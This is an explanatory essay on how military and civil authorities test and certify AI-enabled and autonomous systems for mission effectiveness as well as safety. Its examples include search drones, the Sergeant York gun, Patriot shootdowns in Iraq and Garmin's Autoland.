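# Certifying that AI systems accomplish their missions as well as operate safely

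## What certification tests

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets stated criteria for a stated use. Aviation authorities certify airliners, medical regulators approve pacemakers, and private laboratories certify toasters and power tools. In most civilian fields the criteria concern technical safety, which means freedom from unacceptable harm that the product's failures or behaviour might cause. Regulators mostly leave buyers to judge how well the product works. Medicine is the main civilian exception, and armed forces test both safety and performance.

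A search drone can operate safely and still fail its mission. Rescue teams fly small drones over rough country with a camera and software that marks anything resembling a person. Suppose one has never crashed, strayed into controlled airspace or hurt anybody on the ground, and has also never found a missing hiker. An aviation authority would have no complaint about it, but a rescue team might be worse off with it than without it, because the team would cross off ground that nobody had really searched.

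A real search came close to this. In April 2023 Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan. Private drone teams collected 98.9 GB of imagery, and three computer-vision methods found only four images that might have shown signs of a person, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023). *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) includes sample errors in which a detector run on the search imagery marked tree limbs and rocks as people and missed members of the search team. The detector had done well on a standard set of test images, with 78.6% precision (the share of its marks that really were people) and 84.0% recall (the share of people it marked), according to *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat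 and Anjali, 2026). On 18,759 frames from the search it gave no useful lead. Nobody knows whether Wu-Murad appears in any of those frames, so the failure to find her proves little by itself. The missed searchers are better evidence, because they were certainly in the images.

### Three questions

An authority can ask whether the drone matches its specification, whether it is safe, and whether it accomplishes the mission. The drone can meet almost any combination of these criteria and fail the others, though people often conflate them.

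Conformity means matching the specification. A search drone's specification may require forty minutes of flight, a camera of a certain resolution and 80% recall on a named image set, and an inspector can check each requirement. If whoever wrote it forgot about trees, a drone that meets every requirement will be useless over forest. Safety is a separate property, since a drone that is never flown is safe but finds no one. A drone can also miss its specification and still do the job. Most rescuers would want a drone that flies for thirty-five minutes instead of forty if teams carrying it reached lost hikers an hour sooner than teams without it.

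The usual idea of certification has centered on conformity and safety. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which they define as rules that ensure "safe design and operation". They treat certification as more a legal assessment than a scientific one. Under their definition, a system's mission is relevant to certification only if a regulation mentions it.

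The UAV Challenge, an Australian contest for unmanned aircraft, assessed safety and mission performance separately. Its search event, described in *Search and Rescue*, ran from 2007 to 2014. Each team had an hour to find a dummy called Outback Joe, report his position to within 100 metres, drop him half a litre of water and fly home. The 2014 rules, *Search and Rescue Challenge*, required full compliance with safety requirements and aviation regulations, and inspectors had to pass an aircraft before it could fly. Teams earned points for how well they performed the mission. A team could therefore meet every safety requirement and still score badly, and many did. In 2012, four teams got an aircraft into the search range, but only one found Joe. No team completed the mission until 2014.

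Even this was an easy version of the mission, because Joe wore a high-visibility shirt and the judges delayed flying if it rained or if the average wind passed 15 knots. Limits like these are part of a system's operating conditions, the stated range of places, weather, traffic, threats and users for which somebody has approved or tested it. A result means little outside that range. Venkat and Anjali found that at 117 metres a standard detector included a walking person among its sixteen most likely marks in up to 92% of frames. When the person wore earth-toned clothes and stayed still, as an injured hiker probably would, the figure in their clips was between 0 and 7.5%.

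### The testers' vocabulary

Engineers have a pair of words for the difference between conformity and purpose. In the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the work of a panel that advises the US defense secretary, verification means making sure that a system meets its requirements, and validation means making sure that it performs as intended. Checking the drone's flight time against the forty minutes on paper is verification. Finding out whether a rescue team can find a hiker with it is validation. (The Pentagon's own testing instruction reserves both words for computer models and simulations, so "validation" in a military test plan may mean only that a simulation matches the real world.)

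The board matches verification with developmental testing, which establishes whether a system meets its design requirements. It matches validation with operational testing, which US statute defines for weapons and which establishes whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. In developmental testing of the drone, engineers at a test field would measure battery life, radio range and recall on images with known answers. In an operational test, testers would give production-model drones to an ordinary county rescue team after the normal training course, hide volunteers in a wood at dusk and see which ones the team finds.

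The two kinds of testing have traditionally come one after the other. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this sequence for US Air Force aircraft. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing, and if it passes, it is cleared for use in the field. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges operational testing of major weapons. In its guidance *Mission Focused Evaluation*, the DOT&E office recommends some mixing of the two kinds of testing. It asks developmental testers to bring in typical users and realistic conditions early, so that they find problems that would otherwise show up only in the field, but says an operational test is still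 needed.

Operational testers report on two main qualities. The first, operational effectiveness, is the degree to which a system accomplishes its mission when representative users employ it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense instruction that governs this testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies the term to "the unit equipped with the system", not to the machine alone. For the drone, that means the rescue team, its radios, its habits and the tired volunteer watching the screen. If the volunteer can't keep up with the alerts, the drone is ineffective, no matter how good its camera is.

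Operational suitability is whether people can keep the system in service, which depends on its reliability, availability, usability, and maintenance and training needs. A drone that finds hikers but is under repair four days in five is effective but unsuitable. The Department of Defense lists safety as one consideration within suitability, so safety is only part of its judgement about whether a system is fit to field, whereas civil regulators mostly judge safety alone.

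A measure of performance describes what the system does, such as its detection rate or speed, while a measure of effectiveness describes what the mission achieves, such as the share of lost hikers whom the team finds in time. Some military test commands had been judging effectiveness by performance parameters. In a 2010 memo to the commands, *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results*, Michael Gilmore, then director of the test office, called it unacceptable to confuse the two. Testers who do so may pass a system that meets all its parameters but fails with a real crew in combat, or fail one that misses a parameter but still measurably helps accomplish the mission.

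In *Mission Effectiveness Methodology in Operational Testing*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lambrecht and Simpson (2015) give the Army's unattended ground sensors as an example of equipment that can meet every requirement and still have no military use. They say this happens because contractors need specifications that are easy to verify, so requirements documents fill up with technical numbers and leave out training, tactics and changes in the threat.

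### Why the mission is hard to measure

Mission measures are much better, but they are hard to construct, which is the main reason people use the other kind. Lambrecht and Simpson grade the difficulty for several systems. They rate a guided artillery shell as easy, because it either has the desired effect on the target or doesn't. They rate the Raven, a small reconnaissance drone for infantry, as difficult. Its requirements cover sensor performance, flight performance and how accurately it locates targets, but its mission is to help the platoon, whose success depends on many things besides the Raven.

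Small samples are another problem. Suppose a rescue team runs ten staged searches with the drone and finds the volunteer in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The test office therefore recommends continuous measures in its guidance on *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*. The time a team takes to find the volunteer gives more information per search than whether it succeeds, so testers need fewer searches. But the office's examples of mission-focused measures include detection range and miss distance, which look a lot like the performance parameters that Gilmore wanted to keep separate from mission measures, so the distinction is less clear in practice than the 2010 memo suggests.

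Performance numbers can also be useful forecasts. In the field trials behind *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), engineers used a detector's recall from an initial experiment to predict how a search would progress, and the detector's actual finds followed the predicted trend. That is encouraging for cases where the forecast and the mission share the same conditions, which was not true for the detector in the Wu-Murad search. Other researchers measure the mission result directly. The review *Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care* covers three studies of locating accident victims, in which groups with drones reached the victim significantly faster than groups relying on ground transport.

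Testers also have to know the right answer. In 2024 New York's police tried AI-based weapons scanners in the subway for a month and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Without planted weapons, testers can't tell whether no rider was carrying a gun or the scanners missed some. The problem is worse for the search drone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) report in *AegisBench* that detection software found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night-time drone images, and note that a frame with no marks looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software has missed somebody.

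A miss of this kind is also hard to classify as a failure of safety or of effectiveness. If the drone reports nothing over a gully and the team moves on, the hiker in the gully may die. An aviation authority wouldn't count that as a safety failure, since the aircraft hit nothing. The hiker's family might well disagree, and a medical regulator would care about the same kind of miss in a scanner that overlooks tumours. The line between safety and effectiveness depends partly on which harms an authority considers its responsibility.

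### Who asks which question

| Who asks | Main question | Evidence | Who decides, and what approval permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military operational testers | Can a unit accomplish its mission with the system, and keep it in service? | Field tests with typical users in realistic conditions | Testers report; an acquisition official decides on full production and fielding |
| Military airworthiness and safety boards | Is it safe to fly, fire or carry? | Engineering analysis, hazard reviews, ground and flight tests | The service's airworthiness or safety authority; use within stated limits |
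| Civil aviation authorities | Does the design meet airworthiness rules? | The manufacturer's analyses and tests, under the authority's review | The authority; production and flight under a certificate |
| Medical device regulators | Is it safe, and does it work for its stated use? | Bench tests, comparison with existing devices, clinical studies, depending on risk | The regulator or a body it designates; sale for the stated use |
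| Vehicle regulators | Does it meet vehicle safety standards? | Crash, braking and equipment tests | In the US the maker certifies its own vehicles and the regulator can force recalls; in Europe an authority approves the type before sale |
| Private standards bodies | Does it conform to a written standard? | Laboratory tests, audits, documents | A laboratory or certifier; use of a mark, which buyers or regulators may demand |

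Only two rows centre on the mission question, and the military one is odd in that the people who ask it don't decide whether the purchase goes ahead. Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs the tests and reports to the service's chief. The Pentagon's test office reports independently on the systems on its oversight list. The official in charge of the purchase then considers those reports, mainly at the review before full-rate production, according to the reference site AcqNotes. A bad report doesn't in itself stop the purchase, whereas an aviation authority can withhold the certificate from a design it finds unsafe.

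The test office has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which covers an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those dropped had finished testing or been cancelled. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but reported no case of this. Outsiders will find it harder to check because the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website on July 30, 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

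### When the machine takes over some of the judgement

All of these regimes were developed for machines with human operators. The authority certified the machine, and a trained person decided where to search, whether the shape on the screen was a hiker or a stump, and when to give up. For most small commercial drones, the US aviation authority certifies the pilot and doesn't require an airworthiness certificate for the aircraft. Fisher and colleagues describe a long shift of control from users to machines, from the hammer, whose user controls everything, to the self-driving car, to which people delegate even the duty to follow traffic rules. An autonomous system, which chooses its own actions within set limits without a person approving each one, takes over part of the operator's judgement. An AI-enabled system, in which a learned model performs a function that matters to the result, can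 do so even with a person nominally in charge. If the drone sends the operator only the sixteen likeliest patches of each frame, the operator can't spot a hiker in the rest, and certifying the pilot doesn't test how the drone chooses the patches. Testing the machine against its specification isn't enough either, because a deployed model will meet conditions that its training data lacked. This is one reason the National Academies committee concluded that the Air Force's clean split between developmental and operational testing fails for AI. Somebody therefore has to test the system's judgement itself, which requires first defining what the right judgement would have been.

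## The Sergeant York gun and independent operational testing

In the early 1980s the US Army was buying an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that nobody had tested in anything close to a battle. The gun was meant to travel with tank divisions and protect them from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. When the Army used it in realistic mock combat in 1985, the force it was protecting suffered heavy losses, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program. He relied on the assessment of a test office that Congress had created less than two years earlier.

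### The 1983 law

Before 1983, a single Pentagon directorate oversaw both developmental and operational testing, and the services' own agencies ran the operational tests, according to DOT&E's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*. Each service was therefore evaluating weapons it wanted to buy, and Congress received the results second-hand. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that several major weapons, including the B-1B bomber and the Sergeant York, had gone into production after too little operational testing, and that the data sheets Congress received omitted or misrepresented some test results.

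The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office, according to a letter to the defense secretary in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protest recent cuts at the office (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They attribute the vote to scandals over poor testing, such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York's test failures.

Congress wrote the director's independence into law. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to both houses. The director can go to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, see any test record in the department and send observers to any operational test. The director may advise on developmental testing but can't be responsible for it, and the office's staff are independent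 of the officials who buy weapons.

### A gun that met most of its specifications

Ford Aerospace built the Sergeant York largely from parts that already worked elsewhere, including a tank chassis and a mature radar. A computer aimed its twin 40 mm cannon. The Army planned to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). To get them quickly, the Army left the two competing contractors largely alone and scheduled little testing before production. Each contractor had to meet 12 firm requirements and could trade away any of 43 others to save money, and Ford gave up night vision. The Army also fixed the prices of the first three production batches in advance and tied each order to a calendar date, whatever state the gun was in.

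The Army learned little from early trials. In the summer of 1983, testers had one prototype for 11 days and only eight locating devices to track up to 15 participants. They fired no live rounds at aircraft because no available drone could imitate the threat. A second trial in 1984 was also inconclusive. Weinberger put off the third batch and ordered a $54 million series of tests in battlefield conditions, according to Time.

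Developmental testing ran from December 1984 to May 1985. Army engineers found that the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications they tested. They considered seven of the 22 misses particularly significant. The power and actuation system ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260, and the whole gun for an estimated 21 hours instead of 37. One miss was a safety problem, because no audible signal warned a driver with his head out of the hatch that the turret was turning.

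Ford's warranty covered this kind of test. The company had to fix, at no extra cost to the Army, any failure to meet the specifications under controlled conditions, but it owed nothing if the gun met them and then failed in a realistic battle. Congress had set up an office to test weapons against their missions, but it too tied money for this gun to the specifications. It would fund more guns only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded the performance specifications in its contract.

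### The mock battles of 1985

Operational testers start from a short list of questions about the mission, which the Pentagon calls critical operational issues. The main one for the Sergeant York was whether a force would lose less to air attack with the new gun than with the Vulcan, the older 20 mm gun it was to replace. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command required losses to be 27 to 36 percent lower. A force that lost 20 vehicles with the Vulcan could therefore lose only about 13 to 15 with the Sergeant York. This is a measure of effectiveness because it counts losses in the protected force rather than how well the gun shoots.

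From April to June 1985, the Army ran 51 valid half-hour trials of the Sergeant York. Helicopters hovered beyond the gun's range and hit the force it was defending, and the gun shot down few of them. Four groups of evaluators interpreted the same data differently.

The Army's Combat Developments Experimentation Center thought 51 trials in such varied conditions were too few. It gave more weight to the 1,200 or more chances a Sergeant York had to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. But chances within the same half-hour share a crew, terrain and weather, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials. They also measure the gun's shooting more than the force's survival.

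The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency reanalyzed the trials, excluding those in which the aircraft had posed no threat, which left an even smaller sample. On that basis the gun met the loss criterion. But the agency found the gun unreliable. The Army required it to be ready 90% of the time, but it was ready 64% of the time at best, or an estimated 33% when the agency included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork. Repairs took about two hours on average, and the limit was one hour.

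The Army secretary's office issued the Army's official position on August 22. Its evaluators judged the gun significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults still to correct, and left out their colleagues' doubts about the criterion. The Pentagon's test office agreed that the gun was better than the Vulcan, but only marginally. Its director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat". The office also judged the gun unsuitable because it spent so much time under repair.

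This disagreement was partly about the standard for judging the gun. The Army had asked whether the new gun was better than the old one, while the test office also asked whether the force had adequate protection. A new gun can be better than one that is nearly useless against modern helicopters and still leave the tanks exposed.

In June, a separate live-fire test of the gun, also known as DIVAD, produced better headlines. Ford said that the gun had destroyed six of seven high-performance aircraft and three of three helicopters. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985) reports that Krings told Congress the targets were remote-controlled F-100 fighters and Huey helicopters that could neither manoeuvre nor hover. Representative Denny Smith, the gun's leading critic in Congress, added that an Army videotape showed far more than 18 passes by the targets,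 often with two guns firing. If the gun had several chances at each aircraft, six kills out of seven is a poor measure of its hit rate.

### The Army's reply

The Army's best argument was about range. The gun could reach about four kilometres. After the Army had set the gun's requirements, intelligence from the war in Afghanistan described a Soviet helicopter that could hover six kilometres away and fire guided missiles. Pentagon officials made this the standard, and pilots playing the Soviets hovered up to six kilometres away. Army Under Secretary James Ambrose told Stars and Stripes (1985) that the gun couldn't hit anything at that distance. He said the Army had argued that the threat was largely theoretical, because Soviet pilots wouldn't be able to hit targets from that far away in a real battle, especially under Europe's clouds and among its hills.

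Ambrose had a point about the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the test unfair. An operational test should represent the enemy that the force will meet, and an enemy who knows the gun's range has every reason to stay outside it. If Soviet crews couldn't really have hit tanks from that far away, the trials overstated the losses. But the range argument doesn't excuse the gun's breakdowns or its software, which officials familiar with the results said could never distinguish hovering helicopters from trees, rocks and hills.

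Weinberger cancelled the program on August 27, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. He said the possible improvements were "not worth the additional cost" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Five days earlier, senior Army officials had told him that an abrupt halt would be unwise and uneconomic, according to *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (Los Angeles Times, 1986), which described scrap heaps of parts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The contracts already covered 146 guns, about a quarter of the planned total. GAO's main criticism was that decision-makers did not get critical information about how the gun would perform in battle until its fourth year of production.

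### What the law requires now

The decision to produce the Sergeant York came before the 1983 law. Today a major weapon has to pass through a fixed sequence.

The sequence depends on the legal definition of an operational test. Congress defined it as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". This definition excludes evidence that is easier to obtain, such as laboratory measurements, trials against target drones that can't hover, and trials in which the manufacturer's best technicians operate the weapon.

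The section of the U.S. Code titled *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* sets out the rest of the sequence. Before testing starts, the director of the test office must approve the plan in writing, including its funding, and decide how many production articles the testers need. The director's staff look for realistic threats and environments, equipment representative of production models, and enough data to support a conclusion. They should now reject a plan like the one for the 1983 trial, which used one prototype and eight locating devices.

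The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would do in combat, such as maintenance. Companies that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria. Ford's representatives were present at the Sergeant York's live firings, though Krings thought they had practically no chance of affecting the data.

An assessment that rests only on computer modelling, simulation or program documents doesn't count as the required test. Testers can still use simulation to extend what they learn in the field, and they need to, because they can't reproduce a whole war on a test range.

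Finally, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director sends the same report to the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees. Until they have it, the Pentagon can't make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first run that supplies weapons for testing and starts the factory line.

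Those rules apply to major programs. The services also use a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for rapid prototyping and fielding. The test office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. GAO (2026) found that the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, and that the 2025 staff cuts limit the depth of its oversight.

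### How many trials are enough

Approving a plan means deciding how many trials it needs. The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose the rescue team with the search drone stages n searches and finds the volunteer every time. If its true success rate were only p, the chance of n successes in a row would be p^n. When that chance is small enough, the team can rule out p and every lower rate. A confidence level C means accepting a risk of at most 1 − C that a lucky run has misled the testers, so the requirement is

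p^n ≤ 1 − C

Showing a 90% success rate at 80% confidence takes 16 trials without a failure, because 0.9^16 is 0.185, which is below the 0.2 limit, while 0.9^15 is 0.206. Showing a 95% success rate at 95% confidence takes 59 trials, because 0.95^59 is 0.048. The same formula gives the rest of the table.

| Success rate to show | Clean trials at 80% confidence | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
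| 80% | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |

If one trial fails, showing a 90% success rate at 80% confidence takes 29 trials instead of 16. A weapon that truly works 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting through 16 trials without a failure, so a test of that length that allows no failures would reject it more often than not. To avoid that, testers have to run more trials or allow some failures.

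The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and together resemble the conditions of use. Sixteen successes at noon over open ground provide very little evidence of how a system will perform at dusk in a forest.

### Spreading trials over conditions

Statisticians deal with this through designed experiments, in which testers choose the combination of conditions for each trial in advance. Suppose an anti-aircraft gun might do worse against distant targets, over wooded ground, at night or under radar jamming. Four conditions with two settings each make 16 combinations, and the testers run one trial of each. Eight trials are at night and eight by day, with the other conditions balanced between the two groups, so the difference between the groups estimates the effect of darkness. The same 16 trials give comparisons of the same size for distance, ground and jamming. Testers who changed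 one condition at a time from a fixed baseline would need 40 trials to match this, and they would miss combined effects, such as jamming that matters only at long range.

The drawback is that testers get little evidence about any single combination. One success in one trial shows, with 80% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 20%. Testers therefore have to assume that the more complicated interactions are small and use the other trials to help estimate performance in each combination.

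The method would have helped in the argument over the Sergeant York. Suppose, for illustration, that a gun wins 90% of its engagements inside four kilometres and none beyond. If half the test helicopters stay beyond four kilometres, its overall score is 45%. If a tenth do, it is 81%. The gun is the same in both tests, so a single average mostly reflects someone's guess about how far away the enemy will stay. If testers report the results by distance, an official who thinks long-range hovering is unrealistic can give the long-range results less weight, and everyone can see that assumption.

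### The office's record

In fiscal 2025 the test office could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems. It found four effective (36%), four partially effective and three not effective, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Of the systems that fell short, some couldn't complete one of their main missions, some broke down too often, and some did poorly against the intended threats in certain conditions. Over the previous nine years the office had found 89 of 167 systems effective (53%).

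| | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The fall in effectiveness could easily be chance. With 11 systems, a single changed verdict moves the rate by nine points, and the 95% confidence interval around 4 of 11 runs from about 11% to 69%. If the long-run rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would receive favourable verdicts about one year in five. The fall in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, since by the same calculation it would happen about one year in 17. Survivability, which covers resistance to attack, including cyberattack, rose. The systems also change from year to year, so a low rate may mean only that a difficult group was evaluated that year.

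The office also rates the testing itself. In fiscal 2025 it found the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to the proportions in the previous nine years. Shortcomings included test articles that differed from the fielded system, poor simulations and ranges that couldn't reproduce combat. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office couldn't judge at least one main quality of the system because early testing had produced too little data.

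### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on April 2, killing all three people aboard. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but no one was hurt.

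A Patriot battery automates much of the judgement that gunners once made themselves. Its software follows each radar track, classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, and ranks the threats on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to order the launch. Because a ballistic missile may leave only seconds to decide, the system also has an automatic mode, in which it launches unless the crew intervenes.

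The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no valid identification signal from the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board found that they had followed their rules, but it criticised the classification criteria as too broad and said the training focused too much on recognising generic threats and too little on spotting false alarms. In the Hornet's case, the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

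The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, that the wider air defence network had given crews too little information about what was in the sky, and that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

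In 1983, at Fort Bliss and White Sands, the Army tested whether Patriot could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by flying large raids against it under electronic jamming. The testers were simulating the first days of a declared war as closely as they could. But when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, the same error rate makes a larger share of the alarms false. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 2,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about 20 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles, and a crew who trusted every alarm would be wrong more often than right.

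Two fatal shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, a rate too low to measure with any affordable number of test flights. By the formula for clean trials, showing with 80% confidence that the rate was lower than that would take about 32,000 friendly flights without a mistake. This comparison is rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery. Testers could have learned more by showing crews a crowded, mostly friendly sky with occasional false missiles and watching whether the crews caught the errors. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with the software, displays and training to support it.

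The identification fault had appeared in many training exercises before the war, so finding it didn't require 32,000 flights. The board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

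## Aircraft that land themselves and the limits of airworthiness approval

Patriot's software decided which radar tracks were missiles, and crews who trusted it shot down friendly aircraft. Civil aviation also uses software that makes decisions, but its approval process assumes a trained pilot and works less well when the aircraft makes the pilot's decisions, as two cases show. A light aircraft whose pilot has passed out can pick an airport and land there, using a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified. A military helicopter landed itself 79 times at sites it had chosen, but researchers concluded that the Navy would still have refused to clear it.

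### What an airworthiness authority approves

A manufacturer and the authority first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. If a design has a feature the rules never anticipated, the FAA can write special conditions for it or accept a different solution that it finds equally safe. It works through such questions with the manufacturer in documents called issue papers. A bill from the Office of Rep. Nehls (2026) would have the FAA set stable policy on subjects that come up repeatedly in these papers. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, explains that besides an approved design, an aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires it to be in safe condition, and its operator needs approval for the kind of flying involved.

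One of the oldest airworthiness requirements is that equipment must perform its intended function in the conditions where the aircraft may fly. The applicant defines that function, so meeting the requirement doesn't always show that the equipment can accomplish its mission. Suppose a rescue service fits an infrared camera to its search aircraft, and the paperwork gives the camera's function as showing a heat image on a screen. The installer has to show that the camera does this, that its mount will hold, and that its wiring won't catch fire or disturb the radios, but nobody has to show that a crew can find a hiker with it.

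Engineers then work out what would happen if each system failed. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. These are the usual limits for airliners, with the software level that goes with each:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | B |
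| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No limit | E |

The limits are looser for small aircraft. For the lightest single-engine piston aircraft, FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure once in a million hours.

Engineers calculate whether an aircraft meets the strictest failure limit because testing it would take too long. By the formula for trials with no failures, it would take about 1.6 billion flight hours to show with 80% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, as long as no single event, such as a burst tyre, can disable both.

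This arithmetic doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Authorities therefore look at how the developers worked. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires them to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. For a requirement to reject any runway shorter than the aircraft needs, a reviewer must be able to find the code that compares the two lengths, and then the tests with a runway slightly too short and one just long enough. The reviewer must also be able to trace code back to requirements, because code that serves no requirement might do something nobody has considered. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

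Tracing shows that the code does what the requirements ask. Engineers review the requirements as well, but only for situations that somebody thinks of.

Approval to land automatically does not cover whether an aircraft is good at its job. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) describes civil rules as mainly about hazards to passengers, bystanders and other aircraft. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) says military aviation differs because commanders weigh those risks against the mission, and may accept losing an unmanned aircraft if it achieves its objective. The paper also says that airworthiness depends on shared confidence that a system can perform its mission. In civil practice, though, the mission is whatever the applicant has written down as the intended function, so how much of the job approval covers depends largely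 on that description.

### An autopilot that picks the airport

Airworthiness approval covers almost the whole job of Autoland, a system from the aircraft electronics maker Garmin that lands a small aircraft when nobody aboard can. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, and in 2026 approval extended to twin-engine jets for the first time.

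A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also engages by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for long enough, or if the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, plots a route around terrain and bad weather, and broadcasts its plan on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. Near the runway it lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

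Choosing an airport normally takes a pilot's judgement. Autoland chooses by criteria that Garmin has set, according to the operator of the first aircraft to use it in an emergency, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Software can look up or measure things like the length of a runway or the distance to it, so engineers can define a suitable airport in advance and check the system's choice against that definition. A pilot might also consider which city has a good heart hospital, but it would be much harder to agree on how much weight to give that.

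Other parts of the job are simple or belong to somebody else. Autoland doesn't have to decide whether an emergency is real, because a button, a timer or a pressure reading determines that. It announces its runway and arrival time, so controllers can clear other traffic. The job ends with the aircraft stopped on the runway, which anyone can check. Autoland also doesn't have to choose as well as a good pilot would, because if the pilot is unconscious and nobody else can fly, the alternative is a crash.

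### The first emergency

Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, though not the kind Garmin had mainly designed it for. A Beechcraft King Air B200 was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, according to the operator's statement in AIN. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and flew there.

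In the tower's recording, Autoland's synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes. The controller treated the aircraft as unable to answer and cleared it to land on any runway. Another pilot had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The aircraft landed safely, and its crew flew it home the next day.

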